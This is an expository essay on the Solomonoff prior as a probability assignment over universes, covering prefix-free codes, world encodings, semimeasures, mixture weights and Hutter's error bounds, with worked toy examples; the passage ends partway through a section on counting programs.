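# The Solomonoff Prior over Universes

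## How can a world be written as a string of bits?

The Solomonoff prior assigns probabilities to strings of bits, which are sequences of zeros and ones. A string's probability is the chance that a universal computer, one that can run any program, would print it if given random bits as its program. Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009), an American mathematician, devised the rule in the 1960s as a general method of prediction. The rule belongs to algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the programs that generate it.

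A string of bits can represent a text, a photograph or a table of measurements. It can also represent a world, or universe, meaning the complete history of everything that happens, including what no observer sees. Several authors have interpreted strings this way, which makes the Solomonoff prior a probability assignment over universes. Anyone who adopts it therefore has expectations about what kind of world they will find before they have seen any of it.

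### Priors and updating

A prior is an assignment of probabilities before taking any evidence into account. Bayes' rule determines how those probabilities change as evidence comes in. The rule goes back to an essay by Thomas Bayes, published in 1763 after his death.

Suppose a sealed box prints bits, and we consider only two hypotheses, that it prints only ones or that it prints the results of fair coin tosses. Nothing favours either hypothesis, so each gets a weight of 1/2. The box then prints 111, which has a probability of 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/8 under the second. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability of the data under its hypothesis, which gives 1/2 and 1/16, and then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives 8/9 and 1/9. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is therefore 8/9 + (1/9 × 1/2), or 17/18.

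The same answer comes out without any mention of updated weights. Before the box printed anything, the two hypotheses together already gave a probability to every string it might print. The string 111 had 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/8 = 9/16, and the string 1111 had 17/32. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 17/18 again. In general, if P(x) is the probability that the data begin with the string x, the probability that the next bit is a, given x, is

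P(a | x) = P(xa) / P(x).

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call the weighted average behind P a Bayes mixture. They point out that a forecaster who uses it can predict well without deciding which hypothesis is true.

The example contains two sorts of probability that are easy to confuse. Each 1/2 is the weight of a hypothesis about the law or mechanism that might be at work in the box, while 9/16 is the probability of a string. The Solomonoff prior assigns probabilities to strings, but as with the box, one can derive them from weights on the things that might generate the strings.

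Two people who start from different priors and see the same data will disagree at first. Rathmanner and Hutter note that the starting weights stop mattering over a long enough run of shared evidence, provided nobody gave the true hypothesis a starting weight of zero, which multiplication can't raise. Each later set of weights is calculated from the previous weights and the evidence, but the first set needs another source. For an urn or a coin, that source is experience with similar urns and coins. Nobody has experience with other universes, so a prior over universes has to come from some general principle.

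### Why a uniform prior over strings fails

The obvious principle is to treat all possibilities alike. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so each would get probability 2⁻ⁿ.

Substituting this into the rule above gives P(x1)/P(x) = 1/2 for any string x, because each added bit halves the probability. Even after a million ones in a row, the next bit is as likely to be a 0 as a 1. All longer continuations of a given length are also equally probable, whatever has come before. Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, concludes that under this prior all deterministic methods of prediction are, on average, equally bad.

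In the example of the box, the uniform prior expresses complete confidence in the coin-tossing hypothesis, even though it looks like an admission of ignorance. Someone who gave that hypothesis a weight of one and the all-ones hypothesis a weight of zero would assign exactly 2⁻ⁿ to each n-bit string and could never change their mind.

Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate the same problem with an urn of black and white balls. Someone draws 1,000 balls, putting each back before drawing the next. One could give equal probability to all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences of colours. Only one of these sequences contains no black ball, while about 2.7 × 10²⁹⁹ contain exactly 500, so giving them equal probability means expecting very strongly that about half the draws will be black. Or one could give equal probability to each of the 1,001 possible totals of black balls, and then divide each total's probability equally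 among the sequences that have that total. After 999 black balls in a row, the first prior still gives the last ball a probability of 1/2 of being black, while the second gives it 1000/1001.

So treating all possibilities alike doesn't determine a prior until the possibilities are defined. Solomonoff's construction applies a kind of indifference to the programs that print strings instead of to the strings themselves. Hutter describes it as sending uniform noise through a universal computer, which produces a distribution over strings that is far from uniform.

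### Programs, universal machines and prefix-free codes

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with a tape of unlimited length, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules for what to do next. Most mathematicians believe that Turing machines can carry out any calculation a person could do by following a fixed procedure, a claim called the Church–Turing thesis. Some Turing machines are universal, which means they can take a coded description of any other Turing machine as input and behave as that machine would. Ordinary computers are universal apart from their limited memory, and a program is the string of bits they take as input.

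A program that prints a string and nothing else is a complete description of that string, and it can be much shorter than the string. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand nines in a row with a thousand random digits. A one-line loop can print the nines, but a program that prints the random digits has to contain them.

Most strings, like the random digits, can't be compressed much. Jürgen Schmidhuber (1997) gives the counting argument in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, stated here for bits. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than n − c bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2ᶜ can have a program more than c bits shorter than itself. Fewer than one in a million strings of any given length can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

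Schmidhuber applies this counting argument to futures. Even if programs can freely consult everything that has happened so far, there are too few short ones to generate most of the possible continuations. For nearly all continuations, then, knowing the past hardly shortens the description of what comes next. In such worlds the past is unrelated to the future, so no one could learn from experience. A uniform prior puts nearly all of its probability on these worlds, which explains in terms of programs why nobody who starts from it can learn anything.

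A machine that reads its program from a stream of random bits needs a way to detect where the program ends, but the stream has no end marker. The solution is a prefix-free code, a set of strings in which no string is the beginning of another. Telephone numbers work this way. The exchange can connect a call at the last digit because no complete number is the start of a longer one.

Any set of strings can be made prefix-free at a small price. In 2000 Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, gave a simple recipe, with the string 01101 as his example:

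1. Write the length of the string in binary. The length is five, which is 101.
2. Double each of these bits, to get 110011.
3. Add 01 as a stop sign. It cannot be mistaken for a doubled bit, since its two digits differ.
4. Add the string itself. The result is 1100110101101.

A machine reads the bits from left to right in pairs until it reaches 01. The pairs before 01 encode the length of the string, which is five, so the machine reads five more bits and stops. Thirteen bits is a lot for a five-bit string, but the overhead grows very slowly with length and is 42 bits for a string of a million bits.

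Making programs prefix-free also keeps their total probability finite. A run of fair coin tosses spells out a given program of n bits with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If every finite string counted as a complete program, the two one-bit programs would have probability 1/2 each, for a total of one. The four two-bit programs would add another one, as would the programs of every greater length, so the sum would be infinite. When no program begins another, the coin tosses can spell out at most one of them, so the total cannot exceed one. Solomonoff's original version lacked this restriction, and Schmidhuber credits the mathematician Leonid Levin with introducing it in the 1970s.

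A program need not halt. Schmidhuber describes machines that read another input bit only when the computation requires it and write their output on a tape they cannot go back and edit. Such a machine can read a short program and then print forever, so it can represent a world that never ends.

### Coding a world

The easiest way to picture a world as a string is Hutter's example of a three-dimensional film of the whole universe, at the highest resolution that physics allows, running from the big bang to the end of time. Stored as a computer file, the film is a string of bits. If the universe ends, zeros fill the rest of the string. Each frame shows all of space at one moment, including the insides of stars and places no creature ever visits, rather than the view from a particular camera angle.

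In Schmidhuber's 1997 version, the frames are states of the universe. He assumes that time advances in steps and that a finite number of bits describes the universe at each step. He writes the states in order, starting with the big bang and separating them with commas. If laws determine each state from the one before, a program containing the first state and the laws can print all the others. A program that outputs the string for a whole world is called a world program.

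The string that represents a world depends partly on convention. For example, a world might consist of three lamps in a row, exactly one of which is lit. At each tick the light moves one lamp to the right, and from the last lamp it returns to the first. Reading the lamps from left to right gives the successive states 100, 010, 001, 100, so the string begins 100010001100. Reading them from right to left gives 001010100001 for the same history, and neither string is more correct. A short program can convert either string into the other by reversing each block of three bits, so the lengths of their shortest programs differ by at most about the length of the reversing program.

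The order of the bits must give each fact about the world a definite, finite place in the string. If the world of the lamps never ends, the full history of the first lamp can't come before the history of the second, because the first history would fill the whole string. Hutter says that the details of the coding otherwise do not matter, as long as it is simple.

The convention for writing a world as bits needs to be simple itself. A convention could, for example, flip every bit that is a 1 in the actual history of our universe. Our universe would then be written as an endless string of zeros, the simplest string there is, but only because the convention contains the universe's entire history. No short program could translate this convention into an ordinary coding. The choice of bit order is harmless as long as a short program can translate between the alternatives. The choice of a universal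 machine raises a similar worry.

A world with random events can still be written as a string of bits. If an atom decays at random, it still decays at a particular moment, and the string records that moment. Randomness does affect the length of the program that outputs the string. Schmidhuber lets each state depend on the previous state and some added noise, and a short program can produce that noise only if it merely looks random and actually follows a hidden rule.

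### Worlds with continuous space and time

Most physical theories treat space and time as continuous, so there are infinitely many points between any two. These points are uncountable, which means that even an infinite list can't include them all. A film made of pixels would seem to leave out nearly all of them.

Hutter considers an infinite, continuous space-time in which tiny balls move about. Each point has four coordinates, three for place and one for time. He lists only the points whose coordinates are all rational, meaning that each is a fraction of two whole numbers, so eight whole numbers identify a point. The list starts with the points that need no number larger than 1 (ignoring minus signs), then adds those that need no number larger than 2, and so on. Each stage adds finitely many points, so every rational point eventually appears. The first bit of the string is 1 if a ball occupies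 the first point on the list and 0 otherwise, the second bit does the same for the second point, and so on.

The string covers only the rational points, a vanishing share of all points, but it still describes this world exactly. Rational points lie arbitrarily close to every other point, so even the smallest ball covers infinitely many of them, and these points together determine its edge. The balls' size matters here, because a particle with no size could lie between the rational points. A smoothly varying quantity such as temperature may have infinitely many digits at each point, but one can interleave the digits of all the points so that each digit has its own place in the string.

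Hutter extends the method to all separable spaces, which are spaces where some list of points comes arbitrarily close to every point. He adds that every space in an established physical theory is separable. Separability matters because the procedure's main assumption is that a countable list of facts is enough to determine everything about the world. That assumption is modest given current physical theories, but a future theory could violate it.

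Both authors also use a more general argument, based on the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem from logic. It implies that any theory of the usual formal kind that is true of some uncountable structure is also true of a countable one. Schmidhuber cites this, along with the fact that physicists only manipulate finite strings of symbols, as a reason to doubt that the continuum is more than a convenience. The argument is weaker than the coding by rational points, because it shows only that no such theory can require uncountably many points. The world may still have them. Schmidhuber also quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who saw no reason to give up continuum theories that had been so successful.

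Hutter's coding doesn't require settling that dispute, or accepting the stronger view that nature is itself a digital computer, which *Introducing the Computable Universe* (2012) ascribes to Konrad Zuse, Edward Fredkin and Stephen Wolfram. A string can encode a world even if nothing computes that string. There are uncountably many infinite strings but only countably many finite programs, so most infinite strings have no program that produces them. A prior built from programs has to leave out or approximate the worlds those strings encode.

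A world string encodes the whole history of a world. An observation string encodes what one observer senses, in order, like the growing file in which a robot stores its camera's signal.

### From sequences of data to universes

Solomonoff's two papers of 1964, published under the title "A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference", were about predicting how a sequence of data continues. Schmidhuber illustrates the problem with a question from an intelligence test. The first four numbers are 2, 4, 6 and 8; what is the fifth? The answer 250 is defensible, because the formula n⁵ − 5n⁴ − 15n³ + 125n² − 224n + 120 gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of n and 250 for the next. Testers expect 10, and physicists make the same sort of choice when rival formulas fit their measurements. Solomonoff wanted a theoretical justification for this preference for simple continuations. His theory uses the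 data so far to give a probability for the next symbol, and the mathematics does not depend on where the data come from.

In a 1997 paper, Schmidhuber used the sequence to represent the entire history of a universe. He imagined a "Great Programmer" who runs every possible program on a large computer, and he interpreted each program's output as the evolution of a universe, ours among them. Many programs print strings that begin with our history so far but differ in what follows. To work out which of these universes we are likely to be in, Schmidhuber needed a prior, and he used the one that Solomonoff and Levin had developed for data. He later wrote that this was apparently the first time anyone had applied the theory of inductive inference to entire universe histories.

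In his 2000 paper, Schmidhuber turns to the prior itself. He supposes that the history of our universe is drawn from some probability distribution P and asks what P could be. He counts each candidate as a theory of everything because it determines what to expect. If x is the history so far, the probability of a continuation y is proportional to P(xy), which is the rule from the sealed box applied to the whole future at once. Solomonoff's distribution is one of several candidates he examines.

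Around the same time, the cosmologist Max Tegmark proposed that all mathematical structures exist and that each should have equal statistical weight. Schmidhuber objected that there are infinitely many structures, so equal probabilities cannot add up to one. If each structure gets the same positive probability, however small, the total is infinite, and if each gets zero, the total is zero. A prior that gives each of infinitely many worlds a positive probability must therefore give some a higher probability than others.

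## How does the Solomonoff prior assign probabilities?

Random bits are more likely to form a given short program than a given long one, so the Solomonoff prior assigns higher probability to strings that short programs can output. The exact definition requires a particular kind of computer and must account for programs that stop printing partway.

### A machine that never erases

The computer is a monotone machine, which Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, define as a Turing machine with three tapes: an input tape that holds the program, an output tape, and a tape for rough work. It moves only from left to right on the input and output tapes, but in both directions on the third. Like the machines Schmidhuber describes, it cannot edit its output. Leon Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, compares this to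 generating a world one frame at a time without changing past frames.

Let U be a universal monotone machine, and let fair coin tosses supply the bits on its input tape. The Solomonoff prior M assigns each string x the probability M(x) that U's output begins with x. The output may continue past x, so M(0) is the total probability of all histories whose first bit is 0. U never erases its output, so once the output begins with x, later tosses cannot change that.

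To calculate M(x), we need the programs that print x. Call a program minimal for x if the machine has read all of it, and nothing further, at the moment it prints the last bit of x. Write ℓ(p) for the length of a program p in bits. No minimal program for x is the beginning of another, since the machine would have finished printing x before it reached the extra bits, so the probabilities of the minimal programs add up:

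M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all minimal programs p for x.

Rathmanner and Hutter reach the same formula without coins, by giving equal weight to all programs of the same length. If a five-bit program prints x, then every 20-bit program that starts with those five bits also prints x, whatever the other 15 bits are. There are 32,768 such programs out of 1,048,576, which is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵. The fraction is the same for 30-bit or 300-bit programs. Equal weighting therefore gives short programs more weight than long ones, because there are more ways to pad them out to a given length.

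### A toy machine with four programs

A machine with only four programs is enough to show the arithmetic.

| Program | What the machine prints | Probability of the program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000000… | 1/2 |
| 10 | 010101… | 1/4 |
| 110 | 111111… | 1/8 |
| 111 | a copy of the random bits that follow | 1/8 |

No program in the table begins another, and the four probabilities add up to one. Program 0 always prints a 0 first, as does program 10. Program 110 never does, and program 111 does so half the time. Hence

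M(0) = 1/2 + 1/4 + (1/8 × 1/2) = 13/16.

The minimal programs for the string 0 are 0, 10 and 1110, and their lengths of one, two and four bits give the same sum.

The probability that the next bit after a string x is b is M(xb) divided by M(x), as with the sealed box. Only program 0 and one in four of the copied strings begin with 00, so M(00) = 1/2 + 1/32 = 17/32. Dividing by M(0) = 13/16 gives 17/26, or about 65 per cent, as the probability that a 0 is followed by another 0. If the second bit is 1, only program 10 and the copying program remain. Then M(01) = 1/4 + 1/32 = 9/32 and M(010) = 1/4 + 1/64 = 17/64, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 17/18. *Universal Learning Theory* (Hutter, 2011) describes the ratio as the fraction, by weight, of the programs matching the data so far that continue with b.

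Confidence grows quickly when the data follow a pattern. After ten zeros in a row, the toy machine gives a probability of 1 in 8,194 that the next bit is 1. After 011, only the copying program is left, so 0 and 1 each have probability 1/2 for every later bit.

M assigns probabilities to the beginnings of histories. The probability of an endless history is the value that M(x) approaches as x, the beginning of that history, gets longer. On the toy machine, the all-zeros history has probability 1/2, the alternating history 1/4 and the all-ones history 1/8. Every other endless history has probability zero individually, though together they have the remaining 1/8. Since the copying program can print any finite string, every beginning has positive probability, even the beginning of a history that no finite program generates.

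The toy machine is not universal. It has no program for 001001001…, for instance, so it would treat that string as a series of coin tosses however long the pattern continued. A universal machine has a program for every pattern that a computer can generate, including this one. Suppose the shortest program that prints zeros forever is 50 bits long on some universal machine. M would then give a million zeros a probability of at least 2⁻⁵⁰, compared with 2^(−1,000,000) under the uniform prior.

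### Programs that stop printing

Every program on the toy machine prints forever, so every history that begins with 0 continues to 00 or 01, and the probabilities of those two add up to M(0): 17/32 + 9/32 = 26/32. A universal machine can't guarantee this, because some of its programs print a few bits and then halt, and others compute forever without printing anything more.

Suppose we change the toy machine so that program 110 prints a single 1 and then stops printing. M(1) is still 3/16, but only the copying program continues beyond the 1, so M(10) and M(11) are 1/32 each. Together they account for 1/16, and the remaining 1/8 of M(1) is the probability that the output is 1 and nothing else. A forecaster who has seen a 1 gives probability 1/6 to a 0, 1/6 to another 1, and 2/3 to there being no next bit.

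A semimeasure is an assignment that permits such a shortfall: M(x0) + M(x1) may be less than M(x), and the total for all strings may be less than one. An assignment without any shortfall is a measure. Wood and colleagues prove that on a universal machine there is a shortfall after every string. Any program that prints x can be given a header that makes the machine run the program and stop after as many bits as x has. If the header is h bits long, the programs with the header have 2⁻ʰ times the probability of the programs without it, so at least that fraction of M(x) belongs to outputs that end exactly at x. The header has to state the length of x, so it grows with x, but only slowly.

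It is less clear what the missing probability means for a world. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, notes that one can treat M as an ordinary probability assignment over finite and infinite strings together, in which case the missing part is the probability of the finite string x itself. Lang likens it to the possibility that the universe ends at any moment. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, objects that if binary strings can encode anything, they can also encode the end of the universe. Hutter's film does this by filling the rest of the string with zeros. Under that encoding, a program that stops producing output leaves a world's description unfinished rather than describing a world that ends. The objection supports Sterkenburg's view that semimeasures are mainly a formal necessity.

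Hutter explains that no general procedure can exclude the programs that stop producing output, because of the halting problem, Turing's discovery that no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever finish. A machine that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print a bit on the next one. Solomonoff also described a way to rescale M so that the probabilities of the two possible next bits always add up to one, but the rescaled version, unlike M, can't be approximated from below.

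### Approaching M from below

M(x) is a sum over all the minimal programs for x, and there is no complete list of them to add up. Lang describes how to approach the sum anyway:

1. Run all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, so that one that never finishes doesn't hold up the others.
2. When a program prints x, add its probability, 2^(−ℓ(p)), to a running total.
3. Skip every longer program that begins with it, because the total already includes them.

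The running total never falls, and it gets arbitrarily close to M(x) if the procedure runs long enough. A function is approximable from below if some program can estimate its values in this way. However, nobody knows at a given stage how far the total is from M(x), because a program that hasn't yet printed x might do so later.

Sterkenburg proves that M's predictions, unlike M itself, cannot be approximated from below. A prediction is the ratio M(xb)/M(x), and the estimates of both terms rise as they improve, so the estimated ratio can move in either direction.

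### First the laws, then a history

The formula for M sums over programs, each of which prints one particular string. M is also a weighted average of probabilistic laws, like the average over two hypotheses about the sealed box. Wood and colleagues prove this using the fact that a universal machine first reads a prefix-free code for some other monotone machine and then behaves as that machine would on the remaining bits.

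Number the monotone machines 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write cᵢ for the code of machine i. Every program that makes U print anything consists of some code cᵢ followed by further bits. The coin tosses spell out cᵢ with probability 2^(−ℓ(cᵢ)), and after that machine i is running on fresh coin tosses. Write νᵢ(x) for the probability that machine i, run on coin tosses, prints a string beginning with x. Sorting the programs for x by their opening code then gives

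M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(cᵢ)) νᵢ(x), summed over all machines i.

Each νᵢ is a semimeasure approximable from below, for the same reasons that M is. Levin proved the converse, that every semimeasure approximable from below comes from some monotone machine. (Wood and colleagues add a small correction about the empty string.) M is therefore a mixture of all such semimeasures, each with a positive weight.

Lang thinks of these semimeasures as probabilistic physical laws. A machine that ignores further input and prints 0101… represents a deterministic law. A machine that reads two random bits at a time and prints a 1 only if both are 1s represents a law under which each output bit has probability 1/4 of being a 1. Some machines represent laws as complex as those of a physical theory, with the random bits determining when each atom decays. On this reading, the first coin tosses determine a world's laws,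 and the later ones determine which of the histories possible under those laws occurs.

We can read the toy machine's four programs as four laws with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, where the last law is a fair coin. After the string 01, by Bayes' rule, the alternating law has weight 8/9 and the coin has weight 1/9. The next bit is then a 0 with probability 8/9 + (1/9 × 1/2) = 17/18, as before.

So a random event can enter M in two equivalent ways. A single law may leave the outcome open, or many programs may each contain one definite outcome. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of someone who knows that a cat is behind one of two doors and a dog is behind the other. She can assign a probability of 0.6 to the cat being behind the first door, although the animals' positions are already fixed. Similarly, suppose that a law has a 100-bit code and that each history it produces uses a million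 random bits. A world program for one such history must contain those bits as well as the code, so it contributes only 2^(−1,000,100). Together, all the programs with that code contribute 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the weight of the law.

A computable measure is one whose values a program can calculate to any desired accuracy. Solomonoff considered a mixture of only these in 1964, but the mixture here includes semimeasures because no program can list all the computable measures and nothing else. Sterkenburg gives a diagonal argument for this. If a program could produce such a list, another program could use it to print a string, choosing each bit so that the measure at the same position on the list gives that bit a probability of at most 1/2, given the earlier bits. The measure that gives this string probability one would then be computable, so it would be on the list, say in thousandth place. But the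 thousandth measure gives the thousandth bit a probability of at most 1/2, which is a contradiction.

Levin's wider class avoids the problem. A program can list all monotone machines, including those that sometimes stop producing output, and thereby list all semimeasures that can be approximated from below. M can also be approximated from below, so it is one of the semimeasures in the mixture.

Researchers had long known that M and such mixtures agree to within a constant factor. Wood and colleagues showed that the prior M of any universal machine is exactly a mixture of all these semimeasures, and that any such mixture whose weights are positive and approximable from below is the prior M of some universal machine. Choosing a universal machine is therefore equivalent to choosing weights for the laws.

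M(x) is at least as large as any single term of the mixture, so it is at least 2^(−ℓ(cᵢ)) times νᵢ(x). M therefore dominates every law νᵢ in the mixture, meaning that it gives every string at least some fixed positive fraction of the probability that νᵢ gives it. The bound on M's prediction errors depends on this property.

### Weights for the laws

The hypothesis weights, which are the probabilities of the laws, are separate from M. Most accounts define them using Kolmogorov complexity rather than coin tosses. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the object, or a standard code for it, and then halts. A thousand nines in a row have a low complexity, and a thousand random digits nearly always have a high one.

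A law's complexity K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs its number on the list of semimeasures, and its weight is 2^(−K(ν)). These weights add up to at most one because the programs are prefix-free. A law whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of the other's weight. Rathmanner and Hutter present the rule as a compromise between two old maxims. It gives every law some weight, following the Greek philosopher Epicurus's advice to keep all explanations that fit the facts, but it gives simpler laws more, following Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation.

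M is defined without K, and 2^(−K(x)) can be a poor approximation to M(x), although Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that the two are roughly equal because the shortest program for a string x contributes most of the sum. For a string of n zeros, the programs that count towards K have to halt after printing exactly n bits, so they have to encode n in some form. M also counts programs that print zeros forever, which don't encode n. As n grows, 2^(−K(x)) therefore tends to zero while M(x) stays above a fixed positive value. A better comparison uses the shortest program whose output only has to begin with x, but Sterkenburg notes that even then the two quantities do not agree to within a constant factor.

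Lang weights each hypothesized law by the probability that the coin tosses produce bits beginning with a code for it. Many codes can give the same law, just as different programs can do the same job, so he adds up their probabilities. If a law had one code of ten bits and two of twelve, its weight would be 1/1024 + 2/4096, or 3/2048. A short code guarantees a high weight, but a law may also have a high weight because it has an enormous number of longer codes. Lang suggests the choice of coordinate system as a possible example, since physicists can write the same laws in many coordinate systems.

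With these weights, the mixture formula is exact and follows almost directly from the definition of M. With weights of 2^(−K(ν)), the mixture, which we can call ξ, equals M only up to a constant factor. ξ contains M as one of its laws, so ξ is at least a fixed fraction of M. M also contains ξ, so M is at least a fixed fraction of ξ. The same argument would work for any other positive weights that are approximable from below, so Lang finds the choice of 2^(−K(ν)) somewhat arbitrary. That choice also requires a second universal machine for measuring K.

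Lang himself describes the mathematical advantages of weights based on K. They can be approximated from below, whereas his probably cannot. Calculating one of his weights would require establishing which codes give the same law, and two codes do so only if they agree on the probability of every one of infinitely many strings. Changing the universal machine alters the K-based weights by at most a constant factor, but no such limit applies to his. The K-based weights also give the best error bounds, up to a constant, of any weights that can be approximated from below. Lang concludes that they are probably the better basis for further theory, and that his own are more natural and depend on fewer choices.

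### The same M from different weights

In a discussion below the post, a reader asked how two priors over laws could produce the same M and still differ. Lang answered with an example of three machines, T, T₀ and T₁. Machine T reads one bit and then behaves like T₀ if the bit is 0 and like T₁ if it is 1. Let ν, ν₀ and ν₁ be the corresponding laws. Since T is equally likely to behave like T₀ or T₁, ν = ½ν₀ + ½ν₁.

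Now give each law a weight of 1/3. Half of ν's share counts towards ν₀ and half towards ν₁, so

M = ⅓ν + ⅓ν₀ + ⅓ν₁ = ½ν₀ + ½ν₁.

Weights of 0, 1/2 and 1/2 for ν, ν₀ and ν₁ produce the same M, and therefore the same prediction after every possible string.

The two forecasters can still disagree about which law is at work. Suppose that ν₀ prints only zeros and ν₁ only ones, and that the first bit is a 0. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster who started with a weight of 1/3 on each law now gives ν₀ a probability of 2/3 and ν a probability of 1/3. The forecaster who started with 0 on ν and 1/2 on each of the others gives ν₀ a probability of one. Both are certain that the next bit will be a 0.

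The reader replied that the difference was only notational, because choosing M had already settled every prediction. Lang at first argued that it could matter in practice, because someone who puts all the weight on ν can never revise it, while someone who divides it between ν₀ and ν₁ can. He withdrew this argument after an objection, because ν's own predictions also shift towards ν₀ or ν₁ as bits come in. He still sees a difference in meaning. Putting all the weight on ν means believing that the world began with a coin toss between two courses, while dividing it between ν₀ and ν₁ means being unsure which of two worlds one lives in.

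The reader's objection succeeds when the prior is used only for prediction. Another commenter pointed out an exception in some variants of AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses its actions using a Solomonoff prior. These variants use the updated weights of the laws directly, so their actions could depend on how someone writes M as a mixture. The commenter added that this is arguably a fault in the variants.

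The real M allows even more freedom in choosing the weights than the three-machine example. Its mixture contains the laws of all universal machines, and each of these is a mixture of every law, so one can move weight from it to the others without changing M. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) proves that, for any standard list of the laws, M can be written with computable weights. Sterkenburg also proves that the same M can be written, over the same list, with weights that dominate all other weights approximable from below. No computable weights can do that, so the two sets of weights always differ.

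"The prior over universes" can therefore mean two things. Schmidhuber uses "universe" for a complete history, so his prior over universes is M. Lang first draws a universe from a prior and then draws a history from that universe, so for him a universe is a set of laws and the prior over universes is a set of hypothesis weights. For a given universal machine, M gives the probability that a world's history begins in a certain way. The probability that a particular law produced that history also depends on the choice of weights, which M does not determine.

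## Why would an agent take it as its prior over universes?

An agent could start from any assignment of probabilities to world strings, so it needs a reason to choose M. Some choices, such as the uniform prior, would stop it from ever learning anything. Defenders of M claim that an agent using it would soon predict almost as well as someone who knew the laws of its world, and that M follows from assuming very little about how worlds come about.

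### A limit on total error

Suppose that a law μ generates the history of our world. The law may be probabilistic, but a program can calculate the probabilities it gives. M is a mixture of laws, so it includes μ with some weight w. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, derives a limit on how far M's predictions can stray from those of someone who knows μ:

1. Because M dominates μ, M(x) is at least w × μ(x) for every string x, and the ratio μ(x)/M(x) never exceeds 1/w.
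2. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the bits before it. The ratio μ(x)/M(x) is therefore a product with one factor per bit, and its natural logarithm is a sum with one term per bit. That sum never exceeds ln(1/w).
3. Now average over the histories that μ might produce. The average of each term is zero if M and μ agree about the next bit, and positive if they disagree.
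4. The average of each term is also at least as large as the average gap between the two predictions, measured by the squared Hellinger distance. To find this distance, subtract the square root of one forecaster's probability for a 0 from the square root of the other's, and square the result. Then do the same for a 1 and add the two figures.

Write hₜ for the gap at the t-th bit and E for the average over histories. Then

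E[h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …] ≤ ln(1/w).

The expected total error, over the whole of an endless history, is at most the negative logarithm of the true law's weight.

A law with a 1,000-bit description has a weight of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the negative natural logarithm of its weight is at most about 693. Suppose the probability that some bit is 1 is 50 per cent under μ and 90 per cent under M. The gap is then about 0.21, so the expected number of errors at least this large is no more than about 3,300, however long the world lasts.

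A shorter argument works if the law is deterministic. M gives every beginning of the true history a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Each time M gives the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, the probability of the history so far falls by at least half, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. A single frame of Hutter's film of the universe would contain vastly more than 1,000 bits.

The bound doesn't limit when the errors occur, and 1,000 of them could fill a short life. Hutter gives another bound on the errors still to come, which depends mainly on how much more information is needed to describe the law, given the history so far. In his example, the data are one picture repeated forever, and the picture takes a million bits to describe. The first bound allows nearly a million errors. But once the picture has been seen, only the instruction to repeat it is needed, so the second bound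 allows only a small number of further errors.

Good predictions also lead to good decisions, provided that the decisions don't affect the history. Suppose an agent can lose between 0 and 1 on each bit, depending on its action and the bit's value. Hutter proves that if the agent relies on M, the square root of its total expected loss exceeds the square root of an informed agent's by at most √(2 ln(1/w)). For the 1,000-bit law this is about 37. If the informed agent expects to lose a million, the agent using M expects to lose at most 1,076,000, which is 7.6 per cent more. If the informed agent expects to lose 100 million, the difference is under 1 per cent.

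Under M, the probability that a law has no exceptions can also tend to one, which is impossible under some well-known priors. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given that it had risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days. He treated each sunrise as the toss of a coin with an unknown bias and gave equal probability density to every bias. The probability that the sun fails to rise tomorrow is then 1 in 1,826,215. But after n sunrises, the probability that the sun also rises on each of the next k days is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), which tends to zero as k grows. The probability that the sun will always rise is therefore zero, however many sunrises Laplace saw. If each sunrise is recorded as a one, M gives an endless string of ones a positive probability from the start, and that probability tends to one as the ones accumulate.

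M makes some odd predictions along the way. After a long run of ones, it gives a 0 at place n a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)), which is higher if n has a short description. So if each 1 records a sunrise, M gives a higher probability to the sun failing to rise on day 2²⁰ than on an ordinary day around that time. Hutter admits that this looks strange, but recalls that people expected software to fail on 1 January 2000 because the date was special. These probabilities also have a finite sum, so they can't be high too often.

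Hutter's last argument for M is that it can handle new theories. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general relativity explained it. A scientist whose prior covered only existing theories would have had to choose relativity's prior probability after already knowing about the anomaly. M includes every computable law from the start, at a weight that doesn't depend on when anyone thinks of it. A theory rigged to fit known data also gains nothing, because its description has to contain the data.

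### Counting programs

The error bound shows that M predicts well if the world obeys a computable law. In his 2010 paper, Hutter argues for the stronger claim that simple worlds really are more likely. He assumes that every computable universe exists, and that we are equally likely to be in the universe generated by any program of length up to some very large L. For simplicity, he also assumes that observers see their whole universe, though real observers see only a small part of it.

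Let l be the length of the shortest program whose output begins with our history so far. Padding this program with extra bits gives about 2^(L−l) programs of length up to L that print the same thing. By a theorem of algorithmic information theory, the total number of programs matching our history is not much greater than this.

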